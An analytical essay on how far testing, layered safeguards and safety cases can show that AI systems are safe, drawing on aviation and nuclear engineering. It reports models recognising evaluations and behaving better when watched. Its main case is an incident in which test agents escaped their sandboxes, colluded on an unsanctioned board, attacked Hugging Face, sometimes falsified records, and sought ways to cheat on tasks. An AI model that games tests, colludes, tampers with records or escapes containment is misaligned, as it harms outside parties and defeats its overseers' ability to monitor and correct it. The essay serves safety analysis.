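An AI company can run 30,000 automated attacks on a safeguard. Even if none succeeds, the safeguard could still let through about 100 of a million similar requests from real users without contradicting the test results. A product with a huge number of users needs a very low failure rate, and showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a failure.

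Aviation has the same problem in an extreme form. Its best-known requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that this limit is reasonable. Even at that rate, one of the many systems on board would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule above, demonstrating the rate through testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

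Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated the testing time for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one unit on test. It would still take 114 years with 10,000 units, and manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

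Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for the same number again without failing is 50%. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. So after a short test, most of the confidence in a very safe system must come from somewhere other than the test.

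### Finding and fixing faults

Finding and fixing faults can make a system more reliable, but work by Butler and Finelli suggests that reaching the aviation target this way would take far too long. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

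Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and they see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

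AI developers follow the same cycle when outside testers get past a safeguard and staff retrain the model to resist that attack. The early rounds probably remove a lot of risk. But retraining also changes the model's behavior in many other places, so clean test results from before the retraining are weak evidence about the retrained model.

A system that rarely has to act needs much less test time. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one with a single input a day would need 1.3 years. The second system needs less because each response can fail far more often for the same hourly risk. Some AI safeguards may be closer to this case. For example, a monitor that must stop an AI agent from copying itself out of a company's network might face very few real attempts. Testing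 could then support a useful claim about the monitor, provided the staged attempts resembled real ones.

The rule of three assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as real use, and this assumption matters more for AI than for most flight software. People attacking a chatbot search for inputs that make it fail and share the methods that work, whereas the weather an autopilot faces is not chosen to make it crash. Against such attackers, 30,000 clean trials show that those particular attempts failed, not that the next attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

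### How aircraft software passes without the hours

Since nobody can run those tests, aircraft makers certify their software by controlling how engineers develop it. Under DO-178B, the aviation software standard when Littlewood and Strigini were writing, developers grade each program by how serious the consequences of its failure would be. For the most critical grade, they trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They also measure how thoroughly the tests have exercised the program's logic. People other than the programmers review the work, and developers record every change to the code.

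Test results are harder to generalize for software than for a wing. A wing that has passed a test at 1.5 times the expected load can be trusted at lower loads. Software has no equivalent of load, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. It fails on particular combinations of events, so a program that handles a hard case can still crash on an easier one.

Critics who say that AI safety frameworks borrow aerospace terms without their substance count test data as part of that substance. They are right about aircraft structures, but tests alone cannot establish the failure rate that the rules require for flight software. Critics therefore cannot fairly ask an AI company to prove an extremely low failure rate by testing, since aircraft makers have never done so.

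Some safety engineers doubt that aviation's solution is a good one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) repeat their old summary of the DO-178B position: a very low failure probability is necessary, nobody can prove it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They admit that some people called this a caricature. Others used their argument to defend the standard, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, the standard was right not to ask for a demonstration.

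They replied that good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable product, and that after 20 years there was still little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it.

Standards bodies still disagree about statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends it, most strongly at the highest safety level, but also notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

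The best argument for the process is aviation's clean verification record, but that record built up after the aircraft entered service. It shows that the process has worked for one kind of software, written by people with long experience of it.

### The missing specification

AI companies can't simply borrow this defense, because the process depends on a specification and an understanding of how the system works, and a learned model lacks both. An autopilot's requirements give the altitude it must hold, so a tester knows whether it has failed, but no document gives the correct response to every prompt that a chatbot might receive. Reviewers can also read flight software line by line and ask what each line is for. They can't do this with a language model, because it consists of billions of numbers set by training, not code that someone wrote.

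Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers of such models have to rely on black-box methods, which check outputs without looking at how the system produces them. These methods include random testing and red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system), and in their view provide "very low confidence". So AI developers rely most on the kind of evidence that aviation found inadequate by itself, because they lack what aviation used to compensate for its weaknesses. I think this is a stronger criticism than saying that AI companies don't test enough.

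Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its models should behave, and its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reported how well the model adhered to it, so saying that there is "no specification" is slightly too strong. But the constitution describes character and priorities in ordinary language. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer complies, and no engineer can trace a sentence in it to the part of the model that implements it.

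The gap also comes from how developers build the models. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design a life-critical system so they can verify it later, with few interacting parts whose failures affect one another in simple ways. AI developers instead choose designs for performance and work out how to check them afterward.

The Opus 5 judgment rests partly on the remaining kind of evidence, experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence such experience justifies. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe releases, that is 11 ÷ 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one is not safe. The formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing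 way to measure similarity for software. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly, so its case is stronger than one based on the formula alone, but the comparison with Fable 5 adds only modest support.

### Columbia and the limits of a test range

Computers are now fast enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the doubt then shifts to whether the test setup is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the results does so correctly. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows the danger of applying a result outside the conditions that produced it.

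During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Crater was based on tests with small pieces of debris, and that the piece that hit Columbia was hundreds of times larger by volume. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the model had tended to overestimate damage from small pieces. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

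Crater was based on test data and was known to err on the side of caution, but nobody had shown that it would still do so at the new size. AI developers take a similar risk when they infer from exam questions what a person could do in a laboratory.

### A realistic test of biological help

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that inference directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instruction.

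The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models do very well on written biology tests, but they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial could not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74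 to 2.62.

The trial is much better evidence of readiness than an exam. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers relaxed the success threshold for one task after the study ended, but before they learned who was in which group. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, so the industry body has helped pay for the kind of evidence that critics want.

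The trial also shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic alone has since released Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. Written tests overstated how much the 2025 models helped novices, but assuming that they still do so for much stronger models would repeat the reasoning about Crater.

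### Models that recognize a test

The people measured in laboratory trials have no reason to behave differently afterward. Tests of a model's own conduct have an additional realism problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, because the model can often tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rose from 20% to 80% while Anthropic was training Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two companies used different tests, so the percentages aren't comparable.

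Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

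This shows that models can recognize tests when somebody asks them to. It doesn't show that they do so unprompted, or act on it. The evidence on behavior is mixed:

- In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers studied how models' own values bias their answers. When they told the models that a prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly.
- Other researchers found that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested have little effect on what it does, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports.
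- For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints" of awareness, with apparently modest effects on behavior.

The *Value Leakage* result is partly reassuring. Telling the models that they were being tested changed their behavior, which should not have happened if they had already taken the ordinary prompts for tests. The ordinary prompts therefore probably captured something close to normal behavior. But the result also shows that a model can behave better when it believes someone is checking.

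Developers usually track awareness by counting how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so the count can fall while the ability grows. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the count had improved on the previous model's, but that other analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The same model had the highest score in Li and colleagues' study.

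A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, but researchers with access to its internals can partly get around this. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave this way, then adjusted its internal activity until it acted during tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack the access needed to do this.

Clean trials are also weaker evidence when a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 30,000 trials but recognizes 80% of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it thinks it isn't being tested, only the other 6,000 trials are evidence about normal use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Evaluators can't make even this correction with confidence, because they don't know which trials the model recognized.

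*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside group that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The group had test results, but the model mentioned being tested so often that the group judged the conditions too unrealistic for the results to support a verdict.

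## Defense in depth: whether the layers fail independently

If testing can't show that any one safeguard is reliable enough, a developer can use several in a row, which is called defense in depth. Civil aviation's version is the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Engineers check a design against this rule by assuming a part has failed and working out what still prevents a crash. The Boeing 737 MAX fell short of this rule. It had two of the sensors its flight-control software needed, but the software used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down.

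A spare doesn't help if one event destroys both the part and the spare. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, and the breakup disabled all three. More than 100 people died in the crash landing.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

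Suppose an AI company has three layers of protection against some attack, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The company can use that figure only if one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. Beta (β) is the fraction of each layer's failures that come from a cause that defeats every layer at once. If each layer fails with probability q, the chance that all three fail is roughly:

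βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q at 10% and β at a tenth, the probability that all three layers fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, roughly ten times what it would be if the layers were independent. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real AI system.

| Layers (each fails 10% of the time unless stated) | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| One layer | 10% |
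| Three layers, all failures shared | 10% |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1.07% |
| Four layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1.01% |
| Three layers, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.20% |
| Three layers, no failures shared | 0.10% |
| Three layers with a tenth shared, plus an independent fourth that fails 30% of the time | 0.32% |

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, that cause alone defeats all three layers 1% of the time. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk, but a much less reliable layer would cut it by more than two-thirds if its failures were independent of the others. Even if only a hundredth of failures are shared, the chance that all three layers fail is about double what it would be if they were fully independent.

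Attackers can also try more than once. Over 100 separate attempts, the chance that at least one gets through all three layers is about 10% if the layers fail independently, and about 66% if they share a tenth of their failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that adding a diverse second system, meaning one developed independently, makes the whole more reliable. But they think it is very difficult to work out how much more, and they warn that engineers "cannot simply assume that failures are independent". Two teams that never speak to each other can still misread the same requirement. They conclude that a diverse second system probably adds a lot to safety, but less to the confidence anyone can justify in that safety.

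### How AI developers describe their layers

In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers were adopting defense in depth to limit the impact when a single safeguard fails. Developers add layers during training, at deployment, and through monitoring after deployment.

The 2026 edition covers the same approach. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and track how people use it after release. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that the edition concludes such layers will be necessary, along with stronger institutions and better detection tools in wider society.

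The 2026 edition illustrates the idea with a "Swiss cheese diagram", which safety engineers have long used. Each slice is a safeguard, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. Harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The diagram explains why layers help, but it doesn't show how often the holes line up. With AI safeguards, they may line up often. A company might train its model, filter and monitor on similar examples of bad requests, and a request unlike those examples could then get past all three.

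OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness. To find out whether safeguards fail independently, a company would also need to measure how often two of them fail on the same attack. Without that measurement, it could have excellent figures for every layer and still not know the failure rate of the whole system.

### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) say they know of no earlier study devoted to which AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions. They start from an extreme example in which ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, as often as one technique alone. Under the beta-factor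 model, if just a tenth of each technique's failures were shared by all ten, they would fail together at least 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods of getting a model to behave as its developers intend, with seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They judged each pair by reasoning from published research and ran no experiments. Five of the techniques are fairly cheap to use:

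- In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.
- In training from AI feedback, another model gives the ratings, following principles that people wrote.
- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the result will be better than the supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
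- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and then change them.

Their judgments on six of the seven failure modes follow. The seventh, that companies may refuse to pay for a technique, matters most for expensive techniques.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
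|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models learn early on to fake good behavior | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow training causes bad behavior in many areas | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
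| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they have almost the same weaknesses. In every condition where human feedback may fail, the other two may fail too. A company that combined all three would therefore have perhaps not much more than one layer of defense. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the last condition is the only one in which both may fail, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

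The other two techniques cost more and have fewer weaknesses. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and developers train a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai's table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

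Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. It also can't supply a value for β, since two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they studied. Companies rely heavily on monitors and filters when they claim defense in depth, so a bad result for training techniques doesn't settle whether the whole arrangement works.

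One of the conditions does apply outside training. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using a guard when checking a result is simpler than producing it. If AI work becomes about as hard to check as to do, guards and four of the five training techniques in the table will weaken together.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which lets us examine real layers of defense after they failed. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test ran in sandboxes that had no direct internet access and were meant to keep the agents apart from one another. The agents got software packages through an internal service, so they didn't need to contact public sites directly. Security tools monitored the research network, and staff were on call to respond.

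The internal service was a common cause of failure, because isolation from the internet and isolation between agents both depended on it and both failed through it. OpenAI had set up the service partly to reduce outside access, so a safety measure also became a hazard, like the fire suppression system in Bloomfield and Rushby's account of requirements validation.

Detection worked better than the response. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI didn't link the attack to its own agents until July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning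 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier incidents as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not realize the significance of the agents' communication.

Several other layers were not running at all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists protections that customers' systems have but this test lacked, including safety classifiers, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the test either.

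OpenAI had a reason to switch off some of these protections, because a test of what a model can do has to let the model do it, and the Preparedness Framework itself relies on models that rarely refuse. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, since reading a model's reasoning doesn't reduce its ability. OpenAI had concentrated them on other work, mainly internal coding. It treated an internal test as needing less protection than a product, and that one decision acted as a common cause, removing several layers together without any component having to break.

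Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents themselves in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid, but they accepted free use of its models for the analysis. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

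That last figure is the closest the incident comes to a measurement of shared failure. An agent's training to behave well can count as a layer of protection, since it gives the agent a chance to refuse. Those chances were far from independent across the 533 agents, because many were copies of the same model and they read the same messages. Some agents declined to take part. The 90% also comes from a selected group, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board. Agents that found it had usually received an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat.

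In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues assessed, agents had falsified parts of the record, always in small tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be right only if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts. The agents showed little tendency to falsify their written reasoning. This suggests that a monitor reading it would have been more independent of the agents than one reading only their actions, though a future model might be less open in its reasoning.

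### What the missing layers might have done

OpenAI later tested the protections that had been missing and found that the usual product software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The reasoning monitors that OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

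These results are encouraging, but they come from the company whose safeguards failed, and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope OpenAI had agreed on with Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI also improved its monitors using what it had learned about this incident, so they might do worse on an incident that looks different. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, so the on-call staff's decision in June is a reason for caution about the extra day.

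OpenAI wrote in its technical report that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. It then changed its systems in that direction:

- High-risk code now has to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.
- OpenAI removed the internal service from the research environment where the incident began.
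- Reasoning monitors now cover all training by trial and error, and all tests, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.
- For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also paused some training while it worked on its safeguards. The two network layers come closest to the engineering meaning of defense in depth, because OpenAI designed them so that if one fails, the other stays in place. The pause rule addresses the June mistake by making stopping the default when staff are unsure.

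Some dependence between the layers probably remains. OpenAI uses its own models to review agents' actions and is developing tools, also based on its models, to search for holes in its isolation. If those models share a blind spot with the agents they check, the review and the isolation tests could miss the same problem. A second system built by a different team on a different kind of model would lower that risk, though Bloomfield and Rushby's warning would apply to it as well.

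### Robinson's comparison with reactors and airports

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's model launches, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In autumn 2026, he left after three and a half years and criticized the company in an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that AI companies should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He thinks neither OpenAI nor its competitors have that much redundancy.

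In a WBOI radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that if a tired airline mechanic checks the wrong box, other safeguards keep the mistake from causing a disaster. He said AI companies "don't have that kind of infrastructure yet" and that governments could make it an expectation.

Robinson's criticism carries weight because he helped write the document that is supposed to supply the discipline. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he isn't a programmer or a data scientist. He is therefore a better witness to how OpenAI works than to how its safeguards interact. The June alert fits his description of the culture. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that he has acknowledged he is still working out how to implement his proposal.

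Nuclear plants have had common-cause failures too. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at once. Robinson can still fairly claim that nuclear engineers routinely look for shared causes and have decades of records to help them.

Unlike an AI agent, his mechanic isn't trying to get past the other safeguards. Robinson raised this problem in the interview when he asked what would happen if an AI became better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in. A more capable model might find flaws in the sandbox and the network controls, and also be better at fooling the monitor. Rising ability would then be a common cause that weakens every layer together, even if engineers had built them separately. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers discussing the incident say better security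 controls alone won't prevent similar ones as agents become more capable.

Robinson thinks developers will have to rely on models wanting to do the right thing. That layer would be very different from a sandbox, and so valuable. But he also worries that models can recognize tests of their behavior, which would make it hard for developers to find out whether models want to do the right thing.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Robinson by name. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an Israeli report on his departure, includes the company's response to the growing criticism in general. OpenAI said that it keeps tightening its security procedures, makes sure that its models don't develop beyond its engineers' ability to control them, and pauses training or delays launches when necessary. This response is about caution and mostly doesn't address his point about redundancy. The two separate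 layers of network isolation that OpenAI had described in August come closer to addressing it.

### How much do imperfect layers help?

A defender of the companies can accept that the layers share failures and still want as many layers as possible. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and share a tenth of those failures, all three fail together about 1.07% of the time, roughly a ninth as often as a single layer. Extra layers add nothing only when their failures overlap completely. OpenAI's tests after the incident also suggest that the missing protections would have helped.

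So adding layers can still be worthwhile when their failures are correlated, but the correlation is a good reason not to rely on a number, or an impression of safety, that assumes independence. A company that believes its risk is 0.1% might run a model that it would have kept switched off if it had put the risk at 1.07%. Its confidence in the extra layers would then have led it to take a risk that they don't justify.

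A developer could measure how much the layers help by running every safeguard on every test attack, including those an earlier safeguard has already stopped. Ordinary use doesn't provide this information, because a request blocked by a filter never reaches the monitor behind it. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 40 do, the pair's failure rate is 4% rather than the expected 1%.

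Multiplying OpenAI's 100-fold reduction by the reviewing model's success rate on ordinary cases would be a mistake for the same reason. The few agents that misbehave despite their instructions may be the most persistent or persuasive ones, and the reviewer might do worse against them. OpenAI would need to measure the reviewer on those cases and repeat the measurement for each new model, since a more capable one could change how often the layers fail together.

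Incident records could also help. Nuclear engineers estimate β partly from records of equipment that failed together, and AI companies could collect similar records. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and give outside investigators broad access, including the ability to run the models involved.

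A list of known incidents would probably overstate β, because a failure that another layer catches is less likely to become known. To correct for this, developers would also have to report near misses, in which one safeguard failed and the next one stopped the agent.

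## Safety case: structured argument and acceptable risk

Several high-hazard industries use safety cases to combine separate pieces of evidence, such as test results, margins and records of joint failures, into an argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare providers and managers of high-rise buildings have since taken it up. The paper argues that AI developers have kept the name but lost much of the method.

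### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one setting. Suppose a company wants AI agents to write code on its internal network. Its top claim is that running this model, for this work, on this network is acceptably safe. Nobody can test that directly, so the company breaks it into smaller claims that people can check:

- The agents can't reach the internet from their sandbox.
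- If an agent tries, a monitor raises an alert.
- Staff stop the agent before it does serious damage.

Each of these smaller claims needs evidence, such as the results of staged attacks on the sandbox or staff response times in drills. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the smaller claims, and those claims to the top one. Here, the argument might be that an agent can harm outsiders only if the sandbox, the monitor and the staff all fail.

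Safety engineers also write down doubts about a safety case, which they call defeaters. One defeater for this case is that the agents might take control of the internal service they use to fetch software. The company then has to produce evidence against the defeater, change the design, or claim less. This doubt would have been worth writing down at OpenAI before July 2026, when agents got out through such a service. Khlaaf and West present defeaters as the profession's answer to an old criticism of safety cases, that their writers look only for supporting evidence.

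The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Even if a model fails every hacking test, someone still has to argue that the tests cover the attacks that matter, that the testers got the model to perform at its best, and that better tools won't soon change the result. Outsiders can challenge those steps only if the company has written them down.

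### How much risk is acceptable

"Acceptably safe" means little until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. That level is called the risk threshold, and people must act on risks above it but may accept risks below it. Khlaaf and West trace the idea to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people normally accept in daily life. He also thought that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk and leave society to decide whether to bear it.

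Given a threshold, engineers can calculate how much a protective system must reduce the risk. Many industries express this reduction as a safety integrity level (SIL). The first three columns below come from Khlaaf and West's table, and the last applies the rule of three, at 95% confidence, to the least demanding failure rate in each level.

| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Trials without a failure needed to show the minimum |
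|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |

If a chemical vessel would burst about once in ten years without protection, and the regulator tolerates one burst in 20,000 years, the relief valve has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. The safety case must then show that the valve fails less than once in 2,000 demands. If the regulator tolerated one burst in 500 years, a SIL 1 valve would do for the same vessel. Whether a given valve passes therefore depends on how much risk the regulator tolerates, which the valve's maker doesn't decide.

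Khlaaf and West offer the table as an example of risk thresholds, but strictly, each level specifies how well a safeguard must perform. An engineer can choose the level only after someone has set the threshold.

AI developers do have some figures of this kind. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, and they interpret this work as an implicit argument about risk reduction. A factor of ten is the minimum that SIL 1 requires. The product safeguards that OpenAI tested after the Hugging Face incident achieved a factor of more than 100. But the tests measured how often models misbehaved on chosen tasks, not how often a protective system fails in service. Nobody has said what rate of scheming would be acceptable, so it is impossible to tell whether a factor of ten or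 100 is enough. Collman and colleagues similarly complain that no framework they reviewed states an acceptable level of risk.

Feakins and colleagues see Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as possible counterparts to safety integrity levels (SILs), and they would like industry standards for the hazards within each level. They also mention that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs. The resemblance is fairly loose, because the AI levels start from what a model can do, while a SIL starts from how much harm people will tolerate.

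### Khlaaf and West on "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives. Their argument begins with the lack of a publicly agreed threshold for acceptable risk. AI companies and safety organizations have set their own, and Khlaaf and West say these groups justify permissive thresholds by citing an arms race against China and speculating about existential risks.

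The meaning of "safety" has changed too. In engineering it means keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets, but AI developers often use it to mean alignment or limits on dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and West object that a system can be hazardous while doing exactly what its operator intends. A model asked to translate an intercepted phone call may mistranslate the Arabic and help put an innocent person on a target list. They cite reporting that Israel's military has used AI models on intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

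Khlaaf and West make a similar point about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to an intruder. In AI, it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs and then patching the safeguards. Khlaaf and West think developers now use this weaker activity in place of hazard analysis.

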